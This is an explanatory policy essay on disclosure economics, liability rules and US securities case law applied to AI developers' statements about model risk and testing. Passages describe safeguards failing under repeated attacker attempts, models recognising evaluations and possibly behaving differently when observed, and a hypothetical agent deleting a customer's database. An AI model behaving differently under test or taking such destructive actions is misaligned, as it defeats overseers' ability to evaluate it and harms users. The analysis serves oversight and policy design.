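Suppose a product is worth 100 to buyers if it is safe and 40 if it is dangerous, with even odds. Half of the firms selling such products have tested them, and buyers can't tell which half. Out of every 100 firms, 25 have good results and publish them. The other 75 say nothing. Fifty of those never tested, so their products are worth 70 on average, and 25 are hiding bad results. A silent firm's product is therefore worth 60 on average. A firm with a bad result can sell a product worth 40 for 60 by keeping quiet, while firms that never tested lose 10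 each because buyers suspect them of hiding bad results. Similarly, when a system card doesn't mention a hazard, readers can't tell whether the developer found something bad or never looked.

Disclosure works less well if readers cannot check what a firm says. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) models a sender that investigates in secret and then reports to a reader with opposed interests. If the sender cannot prove any good news, it gains nothing from investigating and may as well report nothing.

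Real readers may also be too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, in which participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) notes that AI developers can similarly choose which benchmark results to put in a model card.

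All the firms in an industry can have a reason not to disclose risks their products share. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of cigarettes. Even the maker of a less harmful brand was reluctant to discuss long-term harm, because the subject could reduce demand for all cigarettes.

### How a duty to disclose can stop testing

Requiring firms to publish their test results may discourage them from testing. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies this problem for tests that are free, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) studies it for tests that cost money.

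Suppose a test of the same product costs 5 and shows for certain whether it is safe, and the law requires firms to publish any result. A firm that tests will sell at 100 half the time and at 40 half the time, which averages 70, or 65 after paying for the test. If the firm doesn't test, buyers pay 70, because they know it would have had to publish any bad result. So the firm skips the test, and nobody learns whether the product is dangerous.

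Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and buyers can't see whether the firm tested. If they paid 70 for a silent firm's product, the firm could test secretly, charge 100 if the result was good, and keep quiet and take 70 if it was bad. That averages 85, or 80 after the cost of the test, so every firm would do it. Buyers would then realize that silence means a bad result and pay a silent firm only 40. Even then, testing is better for the firm, because it yields 65 instead of 40. Buyers therefore learn which products are dangerous without a law requiring disclosure.

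The firm would rather skip the test and sell at 70, but it cannot convince buyers that it hasn't tested. If there were a public register of tests, an untested firm could point to it, sell at 70 and save the 5.

In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing costs more for some firms than for others. Some never test, so a firm that withholds bad results can pass for one that has none. More firms test under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, but they publish only good results, while mandatory disclosure shows buyers everything the firms find. Either rule can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which one is.

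More testing is not always good, though. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and favored mandatory disclosure for sellers. Some information is mere foreknowledge and creates no value. In the example so far, the firm spends 5 on a test and then sells the same product at a different price, but a test is worth having only if somebody acts differently because of it.

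Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the government can find out what a firm knows, using subpoenas and sworn testimony. In Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, inspectors only sometimes catch a firm that hides test results. Stricter enforcement reduces hiding but also testing, partly because buyers trust a firm more once inspectors have cleared it, so the firm can do quite well without testing. More inspection can make society worse off even if inspection costs nothing.

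### What a duty to test or liability for harm would change

If the law requires firms both to test and to publish, the firm in the example earns 65 and buyers learn the truth. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the right rule if regulators could control testing perfectly, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. For example, US rules require companies to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattresses for fire resistance but not for the toxicity of the smoke. A rule for AI would have to specify tests for dangers that researchers are still discovering.

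A firm that has to test may also choose an easy test. Suppose a regulator lets developers release any model that is at least 80% likely to be safe, and that 100 of 200 models are safe and the rest are dangerous. A perfect test would clear only the 100 safe models. A test that also cleared 25 dangerous ones would still meet the regulator's standard, because 80% of the 125 models it cleared would be safe. Developers could then release those 25 dangerous models without making a false statement.

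In Escudé's model, a sender that learns in secret influences readers by choosing what to remain ignorant of, even if it reports everything it finds. Readers do best when only conclusive good news is credible, because the sender then has a reason to run the most informative test. For frontier AI, a conclusive test may not exist. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a higher certification standard could improve matters.

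Strict liability for harm to buyers does not make testing worthwhile for the firm in this example. Buyers would pay 100 for any product, knowing that the firm will compensate them for the loss of 60 if the product is dangerous. A firm that does not test expects to pay 30 in compensation, which leaves it with 70, while testing still leaves it with 65. Polinsky and Shavell find that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory, because buyers no longer care about the risk. In their full model, firms still have some reason to test, because they can adjust their prices to their true costs.

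Liability to outsiders has a stronger effect. Suppose a dangerous product also does 80 of damage to people who never bought it. A liable firm that skips the test earns 70 and expects to pay 40 in damages, leaving 30. If it tests, it can sell a safe product for 100 and scrap a dangerous one, which leaves 45 on average after the cost of the test. The firm therefore tests whether or not it has to publish the result. Without liability, voluntary disclosure would get the firm to test but would not protect outsiders, because the firm could still sell a dangerous product for 40 to buyers who had worked out that it was dangerous.

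The firm must also have enough money to pay. If the firm in this example had less than 50 to lose, it would go back to skipping the test, even though the damage could be 80.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms under a negligence rule take the care that courts require and so never pay for harm. The disclosure rule again determines whether they test, unless courts treat testing as part of reasonable care.

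### Strict liability, negligence and scienter for false statements

A legislature must also decide what makes a developer liable for a false statement. Suppose a developer wants to state that its model does not meaningfully help people make a nerve agent, and there is a 10% chance that this is wrong. A $1 million review would catch most errors, and a claim that passed it would have a 4% chance of being false. A false claim is always discovered, and the damages are $100 million.

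| Standard | Expected cost without the review | Expected cost with the review | What an honest developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $5 million | Reviews the claim, and makes it only if it is worth more than $5 million |
| Negligence, if courts expect the review | $10 million | $1 million | Reviews the claim, and makes it if it is worth more than $1 million |
| Scienter | Nothing | $1 million | Skips the review and makes the claim |

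Strict liability gives a developer reason to review its disclosures further whenever the review would cost less than the liability it is expected to prevent, even if no court would have thought to require it. A negligence standard encourages only the care that courts can recognize. A scienter standard gives an honest developer no legal reason to check its statements, and checking may turn up information that makes it harder to claim honesty later.

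Extending liability to recklessness helps somewhat. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes a company as reckless if it relies on a process despite clear evidence that the process is unreliable, and as wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a process that would reveal the truth. A rule against both would cover a developer that cancelled a test because it feared the result, but not one that never thought of the test.

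Negligence liability can also discourage investigation, because internal findings may become evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that this risk leads companies to bury findings after cyberattacks, and says there is no reason to expect AI companies to behave differently. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbors for companies that report risks early.

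**Willingness to speak.** Under strict liability, a developer still faces $4 million in expected damages after a careful review. If nobody can reduce the remaining 4% risk, the liability works as a tax on making the claim. Dahm and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Corts in which very severe penalties deter firms from making useful claims that are probably, but not certainly, true.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that liability for omissions has a different side effect. When investors can sue over hidden bad news, firms publish less good news. Investors take silence as a good sign, as they do with the untested firm that sells at 70 under a duty to disclose. The paper still concludes that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

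A developer that is required to file a disclosure can still make it vague. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* models a manager who must report news but can decide how informative and complicated the report is. "Our tests did not identify meaningful help" is safer to file than "the model does not help", and developers have the strongest reason to prefer the first wording under strict liability. Under scienter, a developer that believes its claim can state it plainly, but so can a developer that never checked whether the claim was true.

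In Grossman's model, buyers assume the worst about sellers who are vague. That inference is less reliable if the law makes precise wording risky for every developer, because developers with good news then have a reason to be vague too. Strict liability therefore suits statements that a careful developer can get right, such as which tests it ran and what the scores were. Strict liability for forecasts would probably lead developers to hedge heavily.

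### Whether shareholders pay the damages to themselves

A common objection to investor lawsuits is that shareholders both pay and receive the damages. Suppose a company has 10 million shares, and investors bought 4 million of them at a price that a false statement had inflated by $10. The company pays $40 million in damages, which lowers the value of every share by $4, while the executives who wrote the false statement may pay nothing. Buyers who still hold their shares receive $10 per share and lose $4. The owners of the other 6 million shares lose $4 per share, although they did nothing wrong. An investor who held the two groups of shares in a 4-to-6 ratio would break even before legal fees and lose money after them.

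The objection is weaker when the company itself sold the shares, as in many Section 11 cases. If it sold a tenth of its stock to the public, the buyers fund only about a tenth of their own compensation. The founders and early investors, who benefited from the inflated price, fund most of the rest.

Compensating buyers can also make hiding bad news more profitable. *Damages and Materiality* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) discusses a 2017 result by Dye in which raising damages reduces disclosure. Buyers who expect compensation are less cautious, so they pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. Schantl and Wagenhofer later showed that this effect can disappear if managers' reputations suffer when they hide bad news. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model, where news arrives over time, higher damages combined with a suitable materiality standard can lead managers to disclose everything.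 They also doubt the usual assumption that courts eventually learn exactly what managers knew. That assumption would be especially weak for an AI developer's private estimate of risk.

Neither problem arises when the victims are outsiders, like the people at the concert, who generally own no shares in the developer. Damages would move money from the company's owners to people who never profited from it, and the prospect of compensation can't raise a price that the victims never paid. However, the shareholders would still pay for executives' misstatements. Personal liability for the people who sign the filing, as in Section 11, would address this more directly than larger damages against the company.

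### Where the models fit frontier AI badly

Polinsky and Shavell assume that buyers know how risk is spread across products and that a test reveals a product's exact risk. Nobody has such figures for catastrophic harm from AI, and the share of dangerous products greatly affects whether a seller gains from testing. If one product in 100 were dangerous, buyers would pay 99.4 for an untested one. A good result could raise the price by only 0.6, so a test costing 5 would not be worthwhile.

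In the example with voluntary disclosure and hidden testing, buyers' suspicion is certain to make firms test only if the chance of danger is between about 9% and 91%. Below 9%, firms can all skip the test without buyers thinking worse of them. If developers are right that their current models pose a low catastrophic risk, suspicion alone won't make them test for it.

Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, find that firms are less likely to disclose a bad effect when more consumers are unaware that it is possible. A reader who has never heard of a hazard won't notice that a system card omits it.

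The economic models also assume that readers can react to a disclosure, usually by paying less. Business customers can do this for risks that they bear themselves. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build on a provider's AI model pay more for a safer one because safety failures cost them money, and competition among these companies generally increases the provider's investment in safety. This pressure could work well for risks such as a model leaking clients' data. But a customer bears almost none of the harm from an AI-assisted nerve agent attack on strangers, and might reasonably keep buying after reading an honest filing about that risk.

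When the harm falls on outsiders, a government would probably have to be the one to react to the disclosure, and its reaction could make the testing problem worse. Suppose a regulator blocks any product with a bad result but allows untested ones. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that tests earns 45 on average, because it can't sell a dangerous product at all. A firm that doesn't test still earns 70, so avoiding the test is worth 25 to the firm, up from 5. To remove that incentive, the regulator would have to block untested products as well.

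## What tests of AI models can establish about risk

A law that punishes false statements about AI risk works only if someone can prove them false, which is much easier for some statements than for others. The five sentences below are invented, but they resemble what developers write in system cards:

- **A.** "We tested the version we released."
- **B.** "The model scored 32% on the virology test."
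- **C.** "We believe the model does not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack."
- **D.** "Our safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests."
- **E.** "The model may act in ways we did not intend", written after it already had.

Some disclosed statements describe events that should have left a record inside the company. Checking the others requires an experiment, which costs money and produces a result with a margin of error.

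### A: "We tested the version we released"

Standard software can compute a cryptographic hash of a model's weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. If the developer saved the fingerprint of the model it tested, an investigator could compare it with the fingerprint of the model that customers use, and a mismatch would prove that the weights were different.

Even two snapshots of one model can differ in ways that matter. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated hacking exercises from start to finish (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). A model card that gave only the older snapshot's results would probably have understated what the newer one could do.

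Confirming that the tested and released models have the same weights would not be enough. Customers use a model together with filters, hidden instructions and tools, and a developer can change any of these without changing the weights. A company that tested a model with its bioweapons filter on and released it with the filter off would not have tested the product it released.

An outside tester usually reaches a model over the internet and cannot see which weights produce the answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that could help. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents confidential. Both sides approved the code that would run in the enclave, and then the institute's questions and Google's weights entered it encrypted.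 If an enclave also recorded a fingerprint of the weights, an investigator could later compare it with the fingerprint of the released model.

### B: "The model scored 32% on the virology test"

The developer's test log should show every question, the model's answer and the grade. If an investigator adds up the grades and gets 41%, a disclosure that reported a different score is false.

Without the log, an outsider has to run a new test, which gives much weaker evidence. Suppose the developer used 100 questions and the outsider writes 100 more of the same difficulty. Even if the model hasn't changed, the two scores will differ by ten points or more about one time in seven.

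The score also depends on how much work the tester lets the model do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a typical limit is about 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million and let models submit up to 999 answers. Higher limits substantially raised scores on that exam and on tests of mathematics, hacking and command-line work. Newer models made better use of the higher limits, so a test with a fixed limit may understate a new model's abilities more than an old one's. In half of the main runs, though, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which a real user often couldn't do.

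In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and found that scores depended on the effort setting and the wording of the prompt. On the same 92 questions, Anthropic's Fable 5 was right 48% of the time at its low effort setting and 60% at its maximum. Removing a distracting question from the prompt raised models' accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs of proposals.

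Tight token limits can also cause failures that have little to do with ability. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 11 models on the same task under two limits. Eight returned invalid output when limited to 1,500 tokens, but all 11 returned valid output when the limit was 8,000.

A developer could therefore run a quick test, get 32%, and report it truthfully even though a longer test would have given 50%. An investigator could detect this only if the filing stated the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools and the grading rule.

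Readers also need something to compare the score with. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions, and novices with internet access scored 5%. A score of 32% on that test would be higher than the experts' score, even though it sounds like a failure.

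### C: "We believe the model does not meaningfully raise the risk of a biological attack"

A developer that says it believes its model would not help terrorists is making one claim about its own beliefs and another about what the model can do. Internal messages could disprove the claim about beliefs. If everyone responsible for the statement had privately concluded that the model would help terrorists, the statement would be false regardless of what the model could do.

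The best evidence on the claim about the world is a controlled trial, in which researchers give some novices AI models and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Two trials using models from 2025 produced very different results.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. The novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone, so they weren't getting the full benefit of the models.

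In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Their tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial could not rule out that AI cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by 2.6.

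Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect on the core tasks, but could not cite the trial as proof that AI doesn't help.

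The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If a regulator decided that doubling novices' success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, was meaningful, the standard formula gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting it (in a two-sided test at the 5% level). A trial would need about 320 people in each group, which is four times as many as took part.

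Researchers can also disagree about what happened in a trial. The original analysis found that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right DNA fragments for one task but only 12 had assembled the DNA correctly, which suggested that most lacked hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the lab notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong fragments, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used fragments and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 41% succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

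The AI models often gave bad advice on this step, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial may be weak evidence about the models people use now. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it could not run such a trial before filing.

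Computer tests are faster but can overstate or understate risk. Hong and colleagues suspect that they overstate how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. But *ABC-Bench* (2026) had an AI model write instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three real DNA assemblies worked, a better success rate than in simulation. The paper suggests that the model may not always have checked its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory someone showed it the error messages until the instructions ran.

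### How far experts agree

If trials can't settle whether a model meaningfully raises the risk of an attack, a court or regulator would probably turn to experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial before those results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were specialists in biosecurity or virology. The median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median prediction of 40%.

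Even a perfect trial would measure success in a laboratory, and someone would still have to estimate the risk of an attack from that result. The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Their median rose to 0.7% when they were told to imagine that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. Experts who accept all of these numbers could still disagree about whether that increase is meaningful or small.

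The forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk fell within a much narrower range after they had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

To build their TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues measured how often AI safety researchers agreed with each other. They had an AI model write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

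Agreement rose to 68% when the researchers had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence in their judgments. It was at most 59% for every other combination of confidence and discussion. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues kept only judgments with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Agreement on those was about 77%, or 83% on the 50 pairs where a single second researcher had scored both proposals. These are the clearest cases, so the figures are weak evidence about agreement on difficult ones.

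Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a careful second reading would fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on future models, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. More reading time would not necessarily resolve the last two kinds of disagreement.

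Choosing a research project differs from judging whether a model is dangerous, and ten people is a small sample. They also had only about six minutes per proposal before discussion, while an expert witness might spend weeks on a case. Still, judgments of catastrophic risk involve the same sort of expectations about future AI, so a court that hired two experts should not treat their disagreement as a sign that one was careless or dishonest. The chemists who rated Anthropic's September 2026 model disagreed just as much.

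### D: "Our safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests"

If a developer states that its filter stops "nearly all dangerous requests", an investigator can't check the claim until the developer explains what "nearly all" and "dangerous" mean and where the requests came from. A filter might stop 99% of the dangerous questions that ordinary users type but a much smaller share of those from a determined attacker.

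An attacker who keeps trying can get past safeguards that rarely fail. If testers send 300 dangerous requests and the safeguards block every one, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, someone who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent.

The grading rules also affect the result. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government AI institutes tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. When a user asked for something harmful, an agent passed only if it refused outright. A developer that counted partly completed tasks as blocked would report a higher block rate from the same transcripts. The exercise covered nine languages, and a block rate measured in English may not hold in the other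 eight.

The institutes used two AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human graders. The humans could see the AI verdicts while grading, so any agreement with the models would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent graders.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards did little to reduce misuse. The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because people who didn't mention being refused may never have asked for anything a safeguard should block, and some of the questions came from general tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. To prove a particular developer's statement false, an investigator would need that developer's request logs, or a new attack on the released product that used an agreed list of requests and graders who couldn't see one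 another's verdicts.

### E: "The model may act in ways we did not intend"

To show that a developer described a past event as a mere possibility, an investigator needs only a record from before the filing. Suppose an AI agent deleted a customer's database in March, an engineer reported it the same day, and the developer's May filing said that its agents "may" delete customer data. The engineer's report would prove that this had already happened. Whether the statement is false or misleading is then a legal question.

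The developer could reply that the agent had followed the customer's instructions, so the deletion was intended. The agent's activity log and the company's own guidelines for the model's behavior would usually settle that. If the developer didn't monitor the model, the question would be harder to settle because there may be no record. A disclosure law would therefore need to require incident logs.

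Developers might prefer to write that the model behaved as intended in testing. An investigator could check that claim against the test logs, but a model's behavior in testing may be a poor guide to its behavior after release, since models may behave differently when they are observed.

AI models can often recognize a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and among each company's models, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones by looking at the internal activity of each of six models, with scores above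 70%.

These measurements have their own errors. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate a model's score by up to eight points. Every judge also rated real conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by other models.

Models that recognize a test don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much the same as before. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the test. A disclosure law that required an outside opinion would have to allow for evaluators declining to give one for this reason.

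### Which sentences can be checked today

| Sentence | What would settle it | Can an investigator check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tested the released version | Fingerprints of the tested and released weights, and records of filters, instructions and tools | Yes, if the developer kept them |
| B. Scored 32% | The test log, with the limits and grading rule | Yes |
| C. No meaningful rise in attack risk | Internal messages for the belief; large, repeated trials and an agreed threshold for the risk | The belief, sometimes; the risk, no |
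| D. Safeguards block nearly all requests | An agreed set of requests, a grading rule and a limit on the attackers' effort | Only after the developer defines its terms |
| E. May act in unintended ways | Dated incident reports and activity logs | Yes, if the developer kept them |

Investigators could check the sentence about safeguards if the law required developers to be specific. A developer might write, "Twenty outside testers spent 40 hours each trying to get help with a list of 50 dangerous tasks, and succeeded on three." Investigators could compare that with the testers' records, much as they could with the virology score.

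The sentence about biological attacks is harder to fix. A law could make the developer report the evidence behind its belief, including any staff who disagreed, and a regulator could define "meaningful" as a specific increase in novices' success. Someone would then have to keep running trials large enough to detect that increase. METR suggests running them about twice a year, separately from releases, so that each trial can cover several models and show whether the quicker computer tests are reliable. Developers could pay for them jointly.

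Test results would often arrive after a model's release. A developer that controls access to the model can still strengthen the safeguards at that point, but one that has published the weights can't take them back.

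## Applying materiality and falsity to statements about AI risk

A person who sues over a passage in a registration statement must show that it was false or misleading and that the error was material. US courts could apply both tests fairly easily to a developer's account of what it did, such as which version of a model it tested, but would have much more trouble with its opinion about catastrophic risk. A sincere opinion rarely creates liability just because it turns out to be wrong, and the usual test of materiality depends on a probability that nobody can measure.

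The Supreme Court developed these tests in disputes about mergers, a cold remedy, drug rebates and fuel oil. Some of the cases arose under Rule 10b-5 or the rules on shareholder votes, but courts apply the same materiality standard under Section 11.

### What makes a fact material

In 1969 National Industries owned 34% of TSC Industries and wanted the rest. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending that they swap their shares for National's securities. It disclosed the 34% stake and that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors, but not that National's president chaired TSC's board. It also cited a bank's view that shareholders would receive a "substantial premium". Part of the payment was in warrants to buy National stock, which the bank had valued at about $3.50 each although they were trading at $5.25. At the bank's valuation, the premium for common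 shareholders was 2% rather than 22%.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that reasonable shareholders *would* give it weight when they vote, because it significantly alters the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected an appeals court's standard, which covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important, as too low. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. In this case, shareholders who already knew that National Industries held a large stake in TSC and had five nominees on its board might have learned little from hearing who chaired the board, so the Court refused to declare that omission material without a trial. It also warned that if the standard were too low, managers afraid of liability might bury shareholders in "an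 avalanche of trivial information".

An AI developer could make the same argument about the total mix. If its filing already says a model outperforms experts on three virology tests, leaving out a fourth test with the same result probably changes little.

Unlike *TSC*, which concerned existing facts, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with an event that might never happen. Basic denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been talking to Combustion Engineering since 1976. In December 1978 its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Investors who had sold their shares after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure.

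The Supreme Court rejected that cut-off. The materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability and magnitude, considered against the company's activity as a whole. A takeover is the biggest event that can happen to most small companies, so even a modest chance of one can be material. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a court should judge the probability by looking for signs of interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations.

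These signs are good evidence in a merger case because the people holding the meetings decide whether the merger happens. They are weaker evidence about an AI catastrophe. A board that pays for extra safeguards against bioterrorism is worried about it, but the board doesn't decide whether terrorists attempt an attack.

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned how much evidence of a danger a company can have before it risks liability by staying silent. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy. The New York Times reported that investors alleged the company had heard from three medical professionals and researchers about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using the product. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), they alleged that Matrixx nonetheless predicted revenue growth of 50% and then 80%. The company also called the safety of Zicam's key ingredient well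 established, although it had run no studies to disprove the link.

Matrixx argued for a rule that reports of side effects cannot be material until there are enough of them to be statistically significant, according to the National Law Review. The trial court dismissed the case on roughly that ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011) recounts that the Supreme Court unanimously let it proceed. Such reports aren't material merely because they exist, since some people lose their sense of smell for other reasons. But the source, content and context of the reports can provide the "something more" that investors need.

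A developer therefore couldn't safely ignore warnings from three respected biologists just because nobody had run a large trial. A trial with no significant result, like the laboratory study of 153 novices, wouldn't automatically make their warnings immaterial either.

### What makes a statement false or misleading

Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that the company had taken kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought its shares brought a Section 11 claim. They expressly declined to accuse Omnicare of lying and argued that its belief was wrong.

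That was not enough, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Justice Elena Kagan's opinion imagines a chief executive who says that the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. If a rival released a sharper set last month, the statement is false, even if the executive hasn't heard about it. But if the executive says "I believe" they have the highest resolution, and does believe it, the statement is true. An opinion can still create liability in three situations:

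- The speaker doesn't actually hold the opinion.
- The sentence contains a false supporting fact, such as a claim that the televisions use a patented technology when they don't.
- The company leaves out material facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that calls its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, could mislead investors in this way.

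The third route, suing over omitted facts, is difficult for plaintiffs. White & Case (2015), a law firm, points out that investors must identify the particular facts the company omitted, and that courts will read the opinion together with every hedge and disclaimer around it. Leaving out one unfavourable fact doesn't necessarily make an opinion misleading, because investors expect opinions to weigh evidence on both sides. In Omnicare, one of the company's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried a "heightened risk" of violating the law. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether investors had a valid omissions claim.

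In *Omnicare*, Reiser and Eisenkraft (2015) call negligence "the new strict liability" for Section 11 claims about opinions. In practice, a plaintiff often has to show that the company lacked a proper basis for its opinion, which is close to showing that it was careless. An AI law modeled on Section 11 would probably work the same way, so its strict liability would apply fully to test scores but much less to opinions about risk.

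**Silence and half-truths.** Macquarie Infrastructure's terminals stored liquids including a heavy fuel oil with close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping sulfur in ship fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because of that fuel's decline, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, argued that SEC rules required companies to report known trends like this one, and that failing to do so was securities fraud.

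In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue and misleading statements, covers half-truths but not "pure omissions". Half-truths are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. A child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by saying he had dessert, and makes a pure omission by saying nothing. Section 11 covers both because it also creates liability for omitting material facts "required to be stated" in the registration statement. The SEC can still punish companies that break its reporting rules.

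Under a law modelled on Rule 10b-5, a developer that never mentioned biological weapons would be less exposed to liability than one that described some of its tests and left out others. The Pink Sheet's *Adverse Events Disclosures May Increase After Supreme Court Ruling Against Matrixx* made a similar point about drug companies, which can limit what they have to disclose by saying less about a subject.

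The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has twice ruled on companies that described a risk as only a possibility after it had happened. In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside app developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the court held that investors had plausibly claimed this was misleading. Alphabet had already fixed the flaw, but the court thought its discovery could still damage a business that depends on users' trust.

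The Ninth Circuit went further in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, but Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Over a partial dissent, the court let investors sue even though the business had not yet suffered visible harm. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, heard argument in November 2024 and then dismissed the case without deciding it.

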